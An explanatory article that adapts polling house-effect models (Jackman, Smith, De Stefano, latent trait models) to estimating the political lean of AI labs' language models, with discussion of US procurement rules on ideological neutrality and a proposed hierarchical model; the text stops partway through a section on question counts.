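# Estimating developer house effects across language models on contested questions

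## House effects in polls and the same question about language models

In opinion polling, a house effect is the amount by which one firm's figures consistently run above or below those of other firms, or above or below the truth. Statistical models, the political scientist Simon Jackman's among the best known, estimate these effects and remove them from polling averages. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give answers that lean one way or another on subjects like abortion, taxation and immigration. A fairly small number of companies make the models that most people use, which raises the questions of whether each company's models share a lean and whether the pollsters' methods could estimate it. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have fitted the full polling model to AI companies, so the evidence comes from audits that researchers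 designed for other purposes.

### Two firms and one electorate

Nearly every week, YouGov and More in Common each ask a sample of the British public how they would vote in a general election. The public table *Voting Intention Polls* lists fourteen pairs of their polls with overlapping fieldwork between early January and early April 2026. More in Common had the higher figure for Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing party, in all fourteen. The gap was always between three and seven points, and it averaged five.

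One such gap would prove little. YouGov typically interviews just over 2,000 people, and if both firms drew random samples of that size from the same public, chance alone would often put their results two points apart and occasionally three. But if neither firm leaned relative to the other, fourteen gaps in the same direction would occur about once in 8,000 tries.

Both firms' polls showed Reform losing about three points between October 2025 and March 2026. More in Common's average fell from just under 32 per cent to just under 29, and YouGov's fell from just under 27 to a little over 23. But a reader who saw only YouGov's polls in October and only More in Common's in March would have concluded that Reform had gained two points.

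Pollsters call that persistent gap a house effect. More exactly, a house effect is a persistent, systematic difference between one source's results and either the quantity being measured or the average of the other sources. The American polling newsletter Strength In Numbers, in *How to rig a polling average*, uses the average poll as its baseline and puts the usual size at two or three points on a single percentage. By that standard, the gap between YouGov and More in Common is not unusual, since it could arise from one firm being somewhat below the average and the other somewhat above it.

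A firm can also have a different house effect for each thing it measures, so it may not lean in a single direction. In March 2026 a third firm, Find Out Now, put Reform at 24 to 27 per cent, between the other two firms' figures, but it had the Greens at 19 to 21 per cent when More in Common had them at 11 to 14.

Farage called YouGov "deceptive" over its figures for Reform, the New Statesman (2026) reported, but the figures seem to have a more ordinary explanation. YouGov first asks the usual question about a general election and then asks people how they would vote in their own constituency, which picks up tactical voting. Reform had 29 per cent on the usual question and 26 on the local one, according to YouGov figures reported by Left Foot Forward, a left-wing news site. Mark Pack's *Nigel Farage versus YouGov* (The Week in Polls, 2026) quotes YouGov's Patrick English on two further causes.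 YouGov makes its own estimate of which Reform supporters will turn out, and it recruits from its own panel of respondents, while most competitors often share panels. English concluded that the industry average is less independent than it looks because of the shared panels. Firms that draw on the same respondents can all be wrong together, and a firm that differs from them may be right.

### Where the term comes from

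Survey researchers usually trace the idea of house effects to Tom W. Smith's *In Search of House Effects* (1978). Smith worked at the National Opinion Research Center, which runs the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The Harris poll and the General Social Survey had produced different figures, and even different trends, on how much confidence Americans had in their leaders. Smith reasoned that if such differences were common, nobody could join two organisations' surveys into one time series, because a switch between organisations would look like a change in opinion.

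He therefore searched the archives for cases in which two organisations had put the same question to the public at about the same time. He found 38 from the 1970s, and in 33 of them the surveys were within five months of each other, close enough to compare directly. In ten of the 33, the results differed by more than sampling error could explain. Most of the questions were about attitudes, such as views on the death penalty and marijuana, whether people can be trusted, and whether the country spends too little on its cities. No election shows what share of Americans think most people are helpful, so Smith could tell that two organisations differed but not which was closer to the truth.

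He then went through the ten and found that several had other explanations. On recalled votes in the 1968 presidential election, one organisation had named Nixon first and the other Humphrey, and people tend to pick the first name they hear. On environmental spending the gap was 13 points, but one survey took place in December 1973, at the height of the oil embargo, and the other the following March. The clearest house effect was in "don't know" answers, which the Roper organisation recorded more often on spending questions than the General Social Survey did. When Smith left those answers out, the average gap across ten spending questions shrank from 4.6 points to 3.2.

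Smith concluded that house effects were "not a large and systemic problem", though real enough that anyone comparing two surveys should check for them. He distinguished differences specific to one survey, such as the order of its questions, from those that follow an organisation from survey to survey, such as how it draws samples and trains interviewers. Only the second kind are house effects, a distinction that matters a good deal for language models. Smith admitted that his data could not separate the two kinds rigorously. *The importance of house effects for repeated public opinion surveys*, a later journal article, notes that house effects can occur even when agencies use identical questions.

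### Labs, releases and how a model comes to have a lean

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or China's DeepSeek, is an organisation that trains and releases these models. A release is a specific version of a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A big lab puts out several releases a year, often in more than one size.

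Labs build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of a large collection of web pages, books and computer code. At that point it can continue a union pamphlet or a sermon equally fluently and has no consistent style. In post-training, the lab turns it into an assistant by training it on example answers written by people, or by training it to produce the kinds of answers that people and other models rate highly. A political lean can enter at either stage, through the text the lab collected and filtered or through the raters' preferences and the guidelines they followed.

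Labs can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user often never sees. The prompt might tell the model to present several sides of any political dispute. A lab can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model.

For that reason, the same release of a model may answer the same question differently depending on how a tester reaches it. A chat app uses the lab's own system prompt and may add web search, filters, or notes from the user's earlier conversations. Software developers' programs instead send text to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the developers can usually write the system prompt themselves.

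A model sometimes refuses to answer, for example by stating that it takes no position on abortion. The closest equivalent in a poll is a "don't know" response, and Smith's experience with Roper is a reason to be careful with refusals. Two models that differ only in how often they refuse might still have different average scores, because each model's average covers only the questions it answered.

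A model's lean is the average direction of its answers on a stated scale, usually left to right in one country's politics. Contested questions are those on which informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is in dispute, so there is no agreed answer to score against. An example is whether to tax a coal plant's carbon dioxide emissions, as opposed to how much the plant emits.

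### How far the analogy goes

| In polling | In tests of language models |
|---|---|
| Polling firm | Lab |
| One poll | One release under test |
| Survey mode (telephone, online panel, face to face) | Test format (multiple choice, essay, open conversation) |
| The electorate | ? |

The upper rows fit fairly well, except that a polling firm does the measuring, whereas a lab's model is measured. Somebody else, usually a university researcher, chooses the questions, format, instructions, access route and grader (the person or model that scores each answer for lean). Those choices can change the result even when the model stays the same. Such a change is a test effect, and it corresponds to Smith's survey-specific differences. A published score for a lab's model therefore reflects the habits of two houses, the lab and the tester.

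Most of the difficulty in applying the polling method to labs comes from the last row, where the labs' cell is empty. YouGov and More in Common are both trying to estimate the share of British voters who would back Reform tomorrow. That share exists independently of the polls, and every few years an election shows how close the firms came. When two labs' models disagree about gun control, it is unclear what they are both estimating. The cell could hold the average of all models, public opinion in one country, the midpoint between that country's two main parties, or the balance of expert judgement. These would put zero in different places, and an American midpoint would not suit Germany.

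### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about political bias in AI tend to shift between three claims: that lab A's models lean left of lab B's, that lab A's models lean left of neutral, and that lab A intended that lean. The YouGov dispute involves the same three kinds of claim, and they are easy to tell apart there.

YouGov puts Reform lower than More in Common does, as subtracting one firm's figure from the other's shows. Whether YouGov's figure is too low won't be known until people vote. Its record offers some reassurance, since Pack ranks it about fourth or fifth of the seventeen or more pollsters at the 2024 election, but it could still be wrong this time. Reform's deputy leader, Richard Tice, asked whether YouGov was "deliberately playing games". That is a question about the firm's reasons, which more polls could not settle. People can settle it, if at all, by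 looking at the method and asking whether a pollster with no stake in the outcome might have chosen it.

For labs, comparing A with B requires only that both sets of models take the same test under the same conditions. The result can clearly place A to the left of B without showing where either stands relative to neutral, since both could be right of any centre a reader would accept. A claim about neutral needs an anchor, meaning outside information that fixes where zero lies. Election results provide one for polls, but labs have no equivalent. A claim about intent needs different evidence, such as training guidelines, system prompts, instructions to raters or internal messages. A lab may produce a lean that nobody there wanted, simply because of what the web contains. It may also fail to achieve the balance or slant it aimed for.

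### Why governments want the estimate

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers factual accuracy and candour about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", covers contested questions and has two parts that require different evidence. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which concerns the positions their answers take, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs, which concerns intent. The order exempts judgments that the user asked for or can readily see. Vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing information such as system prompts and evaluations. An agency that ends a contract for noncompliance can charge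 the vendor the cost of removing the system.

The White House budget office followed with instructions to agencies in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires them to ask every vendor for basic documents, including a usage policy and a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. Agencies that want more assurance may ask about pretraining and post-training, system prompts, and the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. They may also ask for tools that compare outputs across models, which would allow comparison between labs. Neither the order nor the memo defines a neutral point, names a scale or sets a threshold. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves, which is a fair reason to want independent estimates.

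Federal guidance from autumn 2026 differs by agency. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that treats compliance with the principles as mandatory and supplies contract templates for enforcing them. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgments from its own contract clause, along with most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". The agency kept a right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The clause, whose effective date is October 19 according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, also requires contractors to report within seven days any material change that materially increases a model's output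 bias. A contractor could check whether a model's answers had changed by giving the old and new versions the same test, without deciding what counts as neutral. To tell whether the change increased bias, though, it would need to know which side of neutral the old version was on.

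## How pollsters estimate house effects

Tom Smith could measure the gap between two organisations' surveys but not how much each organisation contributed to it. An election makes it possible to measure each contribution, because it reveals the vote shares that the pollsters were trying to estimate. In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, Jackman (2005) used the Australian federal election of October 2004 to estimate the house effects of five polling firms.

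Australian voters rank the candidates, and a vote for a minor party usually ends up with one of the two big ones. Pollsters therefore report a "two-party preferred" share, the percentage of votes that would end up with the conservative Coalition rather than Labor. Between mid-June and election day, the five firms published 66 polls based on more than 72,000 interviews. ACNielsen, Galaxy and Newspoll telephoned people, while Roy Morgan did almost all its interviews face to face. The Australian National University (ANU) and the news site ninemsn ran a daily online poll of self-selected respondents.

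The Coalition's share in these polls ran from 42 to 54 per cent, a wider range than its results had covered in 22 elections since 1949. Jackman began with an analysis of variance, which splits the total variation into a part between groups and a part within them, and found that 41 per cent of the variation lay between firms. A trend over time, on its own, explained 1 per cent, so the variation reflected differences between pollsters far more than changes in voters' opinions.

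### Jackman's model, line by line

The first line describes a single poll:

yᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, σᵢ²)

Here yᵢ is the Coalition's share in poll i. The rest of the line means that yᵢ comes from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The mean μᵢ is the figure the firm would get on average if it ran the same poll many times. The standard error σᵢ is the typical size of the error that comes from interviewing a sample instead of everybody. Jackman treats σᵢ as known and calculates it from the sample size and the poll's result. For 1,400 respondents and a close race, it is about 1.3 points.

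The house effect enters in the second line:

μᵢ = αₜ + δⱼ

αₜ is true support for the Coalition on day t, when firm j took the poll, and δⱼ is firm j's house effect. A positive δⱼ means that the firm overstates the Coalition. Since δⱼ carries no t, each firm's bias has to stay the same for the whole campaign. Jackman asked all five organisations whether they had changed their procedures, and they assured him that they had not.

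True support can move:

αₜ ~ N(αₜ₋₁, ω²)

This is a random walk, in which support today equals support yesterday plus a random change, and ω is the typical size of that change. Jackman estimates ω from the polls but caps it at one point a day. Because the random walk links neighbouring days, the estimate for a day without polls uses information from the days on either side. This makes it possible to estimate 120 unknowns (114 daily levels of support, five house effects and ω) from 66 polls.

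Jackman fits the model by Bayesian methods, so he has to specify priors, which are his assumptions about the unknowns before seeing any polls. He assumes that support on the first day lies anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent. He gives each house effect a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which is wide enough to allow almost any bias a working pollster might have.

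The last line is the anchor:

α on election day = 0.5274

The Coalition won 52.74 per cent of the two-party vote, and Jackman fixes the end of the random walk at that result. Because support cannot move far in a day, the result also limits where it could have been in the preceding days. If a firm's polls from those days are persistently above or below the path, the model attributes the difference to the firm. Newspoll's final poll, with 2,500 respondents, had the Coalition at 50 per cent, 2.7 points too low, and its estimated house effect is −2.9. But a firm's last poll does not determine the estimate on its own. ACNielsen's final poll was too high, at 54 per cent, yet its estimated house effect is slightly negative because its polls had run low for most of the campaign.

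| Firm | Interviews | House effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | Telephone | +0.1 (−2.0 to +1.8) |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 (−2.8 to +0.6) |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 (−4.6 to −1.2) |
| Roy Morgan | Mostly face to face | −4.9 (−6.6 to −3.2) |
| ANU/ninemsn | Online, self-selected | −5.7 (−7.3 to −4.2) |
| Average of the five | | −2.8 (−4.3 to −1.2) |

Four of the five firms leaned towards Labor, three of them clearly. The telephone polls were the most accurate, but the table doesn't show why. The ANU series was the only poll conducted online and the only one with self-selected respondents, so either feature might explain its error. On first preferences, the share of people who ranked the Coalition first, Newspoll's house effect was only −1.4 and the three telephone firms together averaged almost exactly zero. Jackman thinks part of the difference arose because,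 after the interviews, firms assigned minor-party votes to the two big parties in different ways.

Comparisons between firms are more precise than the intervals suggest. The intervals for Roy Morgan and the ANU poll overlap for most of their length. If the two estimates were independent, the chance that the ANU poll had the larger bias would be about 75 per cent, but in Jackman's model it is 92 per cent because the estimates rise and fall together. If true support in September was a point lower than the model estimates, every firm polling that month was a point closer to the truth, and the gaps between firms are unchanged. For the same reason, averaging the five effects barely narrows the interval. So even with an election to anchor them, polls measure the differences between firms more precisely than any firm's distance from the truth.

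### Taking the election away

Without the result, Jackman writes, the model "unravels". The second line shows why, since for any number c

αₜ + δⱼ = (αₜ + c) + (δⱼ − c)

If true support were three points higher every day and every house effect were three points lower, the model would predict exactly the same polls. More polls would not show which values are right, because each poll measures only the sum of true support and the firm's house effect. The differences between firms are identified, meaning that only one set of values fits unlimited data, but the overall level of the house effects is not.

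With Jackman's priors, the statistical model would still estimate the average house effect as near zero, give or take six or seven points, but that estimate would come almost entirely from the priors. An analyst who wants a more precise estimate has to add an assumption.

The common assumption is that the firms' biases average zero. De Stefano, Pauli and Torelli (2022) note in *Preelectoral Polls Variability* that researchers have usually measured house effects as deviations from some average of the polls, which may be a biased estimate of the vote. Jackman assumed zero average bias in a version of his paper written before the election, but the election result refuted it. The five house effects averaged −2.8 points, and the interval around that average excludes zero.

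If he had kept the assumption, every house effect would have shifted up by 2.8 points. Galaxy, the most accurate firm, would have appeared to lean 2.9 points towards the Coalition, and the ANU poll, the least accurate, 2.9 points towards Labor. Newspoll, which was off by almost three points, would have looked unbiased. The estimate of Coalition support would have been 2.8 points too low, showing a tie in an election that the Coalition won clearly. The order of the firms and the distances between them would still have been correct.

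The zero also depends on who is polling. Without the online and face-to-face series, the remaining three house effects average −1.3. The baseline would move by a point and a half even though no voter or pollster had done anything differently.

Jackman preferred to carry estimates of house effects over from one election to the next. This gives a forecaster estimates to use before the votes are counted, but it relies on firms continuing to poll in the same way, and a new firm has no earlier estimate to carry over.

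De Stefano and colleagues also doubt the election anchor. Using the result to estimate support on earlier days requires strong assumptions about how opinion moves, which they consider unrealistic. If many voters switch sides in the final two days, after the last interviews, a model that allows only small daily changes will count part of that swing as pollster bias. The anchor is therefore most reliable for polls taken close to the vote.

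### How much error polls have in common

The error shared by all the polls in Australia in 2004 may have been unusually large, so estimating its usual size requires comparing many elections with their polls. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) does this for the United States, using 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. Its model gives each election its own bias, which all of its polls share and which may drift steadily as the vote approaches. The model treats all other error, including house effects, as scatter around that shared bias.

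The typical error of a poll (its root mean square error) was 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins of error imply. The shared bias, ignoring direction, averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. The same model returned about 0.2 points when run on simulated polls with no shared bias, so the method itself produces little of the measured bias. By these figures, the 2004 Australian polls did somewhat worse than average.

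Different firms' polls probably miss in the same direction because the firms have trouble reaching the same kinds of people, use similar rules to guess who will vote, and correct for missing respondents in similar ways. Polls for different offices in one state also tended to miss in the same direction, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50.

Over the whole collection, though, the errors centred on roughly zero, and neither party had a lasting advantage. This supports the zero-average assumption more than Jackman's result did. The assumption was about right across sixteen years of American elections, but wrong by a point or two in a typical single election. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues think the long-run balance is unsurprising, since pollsters have good reason to notice and correct a persistent bias towards one party. That balance is of little help to a forecaster in the middle of a campaign,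 because nobody yet knows which way the current polls are wrong.

Averaging more polls reduces the scatter but not the bias the polls share, so an average of many polls can be very precise and still wrong. Estimates of change over time are more reliable if the shared bias is constant, because subtracting one month's average from another's cancels it.

The exact sizes deserve some caution. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, warn that typical models of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the election. The "twice the margin of error" figure has also become a rule of thumb, which is not justified. A reader commenting on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, pointed out that bias does not normally shrink as samples grow, so doubling a poll's margin makes little sense as a general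 correction. Andrew Gelman, a co-author of the paper that reported the figure, agreed that it was only a convenient summary of the paper's results.

The post also explains that when an analyst adds the polling firm to the model, some of the apparent random error in an individual poll is counted as bias, because it can now be attributed to the firm. The average bias across all the election's polls stays the same. Estimating each firm's house effect more accurately therefore doesn't reveal an error that all the firms share.

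Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2019), in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, added house effects to the Shirani-Mehr model and ran into this problem, asking how anyone could isolate a bias present in every poll without outside information. As a partial solution, they looked for a measurable cause. Undecided voters averaged 5.1 per cent in national polls in the last week of the 2016 presidential campaign, against 3.5 per cent in 2012, and pollsters commonly drop them or divide them between the candidates by a fixed rule. Using 1,905 state polls, they attributed a sizeable part of the increase in bias in 2016 to undecided voters who did not split as those rules assume. They still needed the election results to measure the bias.

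### Separate terms for firm, method and shared error

Later models estimate several kinds of error at once. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, describe one that they built for The Economist, whose forecast of the presidential race combined state and national polls. It is a hierarchical model, in which the effects of individual firms count as draws from one common distribution. Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2025), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, write out all its terms. For a state poll they add up like this:

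logit(πᵢ) = true support + shared error + firm + mode + population + nonresponse + noise

πᵢ is the chance that a respondent in poll i backs the Democrat rather than the Republican. The logit of a share p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a change of scale that stops the sum from producing shares below zero or above 100 per cent. Near 50 per cent, a shift of 0.04 on the logit scale is about one point.

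| Term | What it stands for | Polls that have it in common |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Mistakes that the whole industry makes | All polls of a state, with related errors in similar states |
| Firm | The house effect | All polls by one firm |
| Mode | Telephone, online and so on | All polls that use the mode |
| Population | Likely voters, registered voters or all adults | All polls of that population |
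| Nonresponse | Whether the firm adjusts for its respondents' party leanings, with an effect that can change over time | All polls on one side of that divide |
| Noise | Whatever remains | None, since each poll has its own |

The ANU poll was the only online poll in Jackman's data, but American elections have many telephone firms and many online ones, so a model has some chance of separating a firm's habits from the effects of its mode. The house effect is then the difference that remains after the model has allowed for the firm's methods, so two telephone firms that both run three points low might have house effects near zero.

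Each of these separations depends on an assumption about what counts as zero. The firm, mode and population effects all have priors centred on zero. For nonresponse, Heidemanns and colleagues use polls that adjust for party as the standard and estimate the bias of other polls relative to them. The 2024 version replaced this term with one for polls paid for by a party or its allies. The new term shifts Democratic-sponsored and Republican-sponsored polls by equal amounts in opposite directions, which assumes that sponsors on both sides distort polls equally.

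A forecast cannot use the election result, so the Economist team used a prediction based on economic growth, the president's approval rating and past results. They started the random walk from that prediction on election day and ran it backwards. As polls accumulate, the model gives them more weight relative to the prediction.

The shared-error term allows for the industry-wide mistakes that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues measured, but it works differently from a house effect. Its prior is also centred on zero, and an error common to all the polls cannot be detected from the polls alone, so the term mainly widens the forecast's range. When Heidemanns and colleagues applied the model to 2016 in retrospect, it still overestimated Hillary Clinton's support in key Midwestern states because the state polls had done so, though with less certainty than a plain average of the polls would have given.

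Han and colleagues tested how much a forecast depends on assuming that the polls' shared error is centred on zero. Using the polls available two weeks before the 2016 election, they shifted that centre by an amount worth about one point in an even race. When they assumed a bias in the Democrat's favour, her estimated support fell in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and enough electoral votes switched candidates to noticeably change the forecast odds of winning. Those odds can therefore depend on an assumption that cannot be checked against the polls.

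Another of their tests bears on whether a term measures what its label suggests. In 2016 the economic and political indicators pointed to a tight race, while the polls showed a comfortable Democratic lead. Han and colleagues kept the same polls and changed only the model's assumption about how closely states move together. When they made it harder for all states to move in step, the estimated mode and population effects grew, because those terms absorbed more of the nationwide gap between the polls and the indicators. Heidemanns and colleagues had cautioned that their model estimates many quantities from relatively few polls, which makes it sensitive to the priors they chose.

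### Measuring the spread and leaving the centre alone

De Stefano and colleagues avoided the problem of the missing anchor by asking a narrower question. They did not try to recover the true vote. They wanted to know how much of the disagreement among Italian polls came from differences between firms, and for that they needed no election result. Their model for the share of party p in a poll by firm s on day t is

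y = π + b × (m + ε)

π is the party's true share that day plus whatever bias all the firms have in common, and the model makes no attempt to split the two. m is the firm's house effect for that party, and ε is the random variation from one of the firm's polls to the next. The multiplier b is the poll's standard error under simple random sampling, so an m of 1 means a house effect as large as the sampling error. In a poll of 1,000 people with a party on 25 per cent, that is about 1.4 points. Putting effects in these units makes small and large parties comparable.

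House effects for a party come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and the random variation has variance σ². The analysis estimates both variances from the polls, whereas Jackman fixed the spread of his house effects in advance. The ratio τ²/(τ² + σ²), called the intraclass correlation, is the fraction of the variance around the trend that is due to the firm.

De Stefano and colleagues applied the model to three general elections, with 46 polls by six firms in 2006, 46 by eight in 2008 and 89 by fourteen in 2013. In each election, the variation between firms was similar to or larger than the variation within them, so the firm accounted for roughly half or more of the total variation. To check that the method does not find house effects where there are none, they also simulated polls without house effects. In those simulations, the variation within firms was larger than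 the variation between them.

House effects were larger when new parties appeared, especially in 2013, when the Five Star Movement stood for the first time and won about a quarter of the vote. Pollsters often correct their samples by asking people how they voted last time, but this helps little with a party that did not exist at the previous election. The 2013 polls also had the largest errors against the result, but three elections are too few to establish that house effects and polling errors generally rise together.

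The estimates for individual firms call for more caution than the overall spread. A hierarchical model pulls a firm's estimate towards zero when the firm has published few polls, and in 2013 some firms published only one while another published 19. Ipsos's small estimated house effects in 2006 may be due entirely to how few polls it had done. Tecnè's small estimates in 2013 are better evidence of small house effects, because it had published two to four times as many polls as other firms. The basic model also assumes that each house effect stays constant during a campaign, but in a variant that relaxed this assumption, firms' figures for some parties converged as the 2013 vote approached.

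The paper also recommends the method for surveys of government approval and policy preferences. Most of these questions never go to a vote, and the model works without one. But without a vote to compare against, any bias common to all the firms stays in π and can't be detected.

### Opinion series that never meet an election

Political scientists have long tracked opinions that elections do not measure. The American researcher James Stimson, for example, uses hundreds of survey questions on subjects such as welfare and the environment to build "policy mood", an annual index of how liberal the public's policy preferences are. Some questions attract more liberal answers because of their wording, so Stimson compares each question only with its own earlier and later results. If support for more school spending rises from 50 to 55 per cent on the same wording, that counts as a liberal move, and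 the index combines many such moves. The level of the index is set by convention, so a reading of 60 does not mean that 60 per cent of Americans are liberals.

Comparing countries is harder, because surveys in different places often ask different questions in different years. Claassen's *Estimating Smooth Country–Year Panels of Public Opinion* (2018) tackles this for public support for democracy, using what statisticians call a latent trait model. The trait is the attitude itself, which nobody observes directly, and the survey answers are imperfect signs of it. The simplest version of such a model is

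logit(p) = θ − κ

where p is the share of people in a country who give the pro-democracy answer to a question in a given year. θ is that country's support for democracy in that year, and κ is how hard the question is to agree with. If 80 per cent of a country's respondents reject military rule, they may be strongly committed to democracy, or military rule may just be easy to reject. Asking the same question elsewhere shows which country is more committed, and asking several questions in one place shows which of them are harder. But adding the same number to every θ and every κ changes no predicted answer. This is Jackman's problem again, with questions in place of polling firms.

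Modellers get around this by fixing the scale by convention. They commonly set the mean of θ, across all the countries and years in the data, to zero and its standard deviation to one. Zero then means average support for democracy in those surveys, so adding a dozen countries with weaker support would lower the average and raise every other country's score.

Jackman's zero constraint assumed that the firms' errors cancelled out, and the 2004 election showed that they didn't. Setting the average country to zero looks similar, but it makes no claim about the world, so no evidence could refute it. A country's positive score therefore shows only that its people favour democracy more than the average country in the data does, not that most of them favour it.

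Researchers can still test everything else about such a model. Claassen fitted six versions and checked, among other things, how closely each predicted the survey responses and whether the resulting scores behaved as a measure of democratic support should. *Modeling Dynamic Comparative Public Opinion*, which develops the approach further, also argues for its model partly because it fits the data better. A good fit supports the ranking of countries and the direction each is moving, but not the overall level of the scores, because shifting every score by the same amount and adjusting the question difficulties to match would leave the fit unchanged.

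## A hierarchical model of lab lean

The polling models carry over to labs with a few changes. Suppose testers put political questions to several labs' releases, and a grader scores each answer from −100, the far left of the scale, to +100, the far right. One answer's score is then a sum of six terms:

score = question baseline + lab effect + release effect + lab-by-topic effect + test effect + noise

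In symbols, for question i, lab j, release r, topic k and test t:

y = βᵢ + δⱼ + ρᵣ + γⱼₖ + ηₜ + ε

The lab effect δⱼ is the house effect, with the same symbol as in Jackman's model. Lab effects come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_lab. A release effect is the amount by which one release departs from its lab's usual lean. Release effects come from another normal distribution, with standard deviation σ_release, and correspond to the variation between one firm's polls in De Stefano's Italian model. A lab effect of zero means only that the lab is average, because there is no election result to anchor the scale.

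### What each term needs

Question baselines can differ widely. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put 46 American survey questions to about 40 language models. On health care and climate, a large majority of the models were left of the average strong Democrat, while on gun control and taxes most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. If testers asked one lab's models mainly about health care and another's mainly about guns, plain averages would put the first lab further left even if both labs' models would answer every question identically. Estimating the baselines requires putting the same questions to several labs' models, and even then refusals can distort the plain averages.

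Estimating the lab effect requires data from several labs, and estimating the release effect requires at least two releases from some of them. When a lab has only one release, its own data cannot separate the lab's lean from the release's, so the estimate depends on how much releases vary within other labs. The equation needs both effects because it would otherwise
 count every answer as independent evidence about the lab, if the release effect were missing, or treat two releases from one lab as unrelated, if the lab effect were missing. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of knowledge, groups models by family in its regressions and warns that the confidence intervals would otherwise be too narrow.

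The model includes a lab-by-topic effect because a lab's models may lean left on one subject and right on another. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Mistral Large gave liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Without a lab-by-topic effect, Mistral's estimated lean would depend on how many policing questions the test included. Estimating the effect takes several questions per topic and several releases per lab, since one release's conservatism on policing might not carry over to the next. Interactions of this kind can be large. In multilingual reasoning tests, *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) attributed 46 per cent of the variation in scores to particular pairings of model and benchmark, more than to the models' overall differences.

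Researchers can measure a test effect only if they give the same releases at least two tests. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, did so with Swiss material and found that models which leaned left on a questionnaire were near the centre on real referendums. If researchers use only one test, its effect can't be separated from the question baselines. Labs can still be compared if the test shifts every lab's models equally, but it may not. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that audits may partly measure how a model adapts to whoever seems to be asking. If that adaptation differs between labs, the equation would need a separate test effect for each lab.

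Adding more questions in the same format does not shrink a test effect. For example, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the contribution of a scoring method shrinks only when researchers average over different designs. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical framework for estimating a grader's reliability and answering the main research question at the same time.

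Noise is the variation in a release's answers when a tester repeats the same question, so measuring it takes repeats. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which deals with benchmarks graded by language models, a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor". The noise term also absorbs any effects left out of the equation. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) estimates variances for provider, brand, language and prompt but leaves out their interactions, and it cautions that its residual is therefore not pure repeat noise.

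### Two labs with the same average

Suppose σ_lab and σ_release are both 4 points, and each release has answered so many questions that its average is practically exact. Labs A and B both average −5, lab A across three releases and lab B across one.

When a single release scores −5, the lab may lean left, or the release may be unusual for its lab. Because the two standard deviations are equal, the best guess assigns half of the −5 to each cause, and lab B's estimated effect is −2.5. Three releases that average −5 are harder to put down to chance, because individual departures partly cancel in an average. The estimate for any lab is its raw average multiplied by a weight:

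weight = σ²_lab / (σ²_lab + σ²_release / n)

where n is the number of releases.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 3 | 1 |
| Raw average | −5 | −5 |
| Weight | 16/(16 + 16/3) = 0.75 | 16/(16 + 16) = 0.5 |
| Estimated lab effect | −3.75 | −2.5 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Probability that the lab is left of the average lab | 97% | 81% |

This is partial pooling, which pulls each lab's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly for labs with fewer releases. The posterior standard deviation measures the uncertainty that remains after accounting for the data. For a lab with one release, the weight equals the variance share, which is De Stefano's intraclass correlation with labs in place of firms. In this example, that share is one half.

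The estimated gap between the two labs is 1.25 points with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so either could easily be further left, and the table does not show that lab B is more moderate. If lab B released two more models and its average stayed at −5, its estimate would move to −3.75 as well. Ranking labs by their pooled estimates tends to put those with few releases near the middle, as may have happened to Ipsos in the Italian polls.

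### Why more questions do not help

Real tests have a limited number of questions, and scores for single answers vary widely. Suppose their standard deviation is 40 points. *PoliticsBench* (2026) reported smaller standard deviations on a scale of the same length, 13 points for Claude and 31 for Grok, but these were across scores for 20 whole role-play scenarios rather than single answers.

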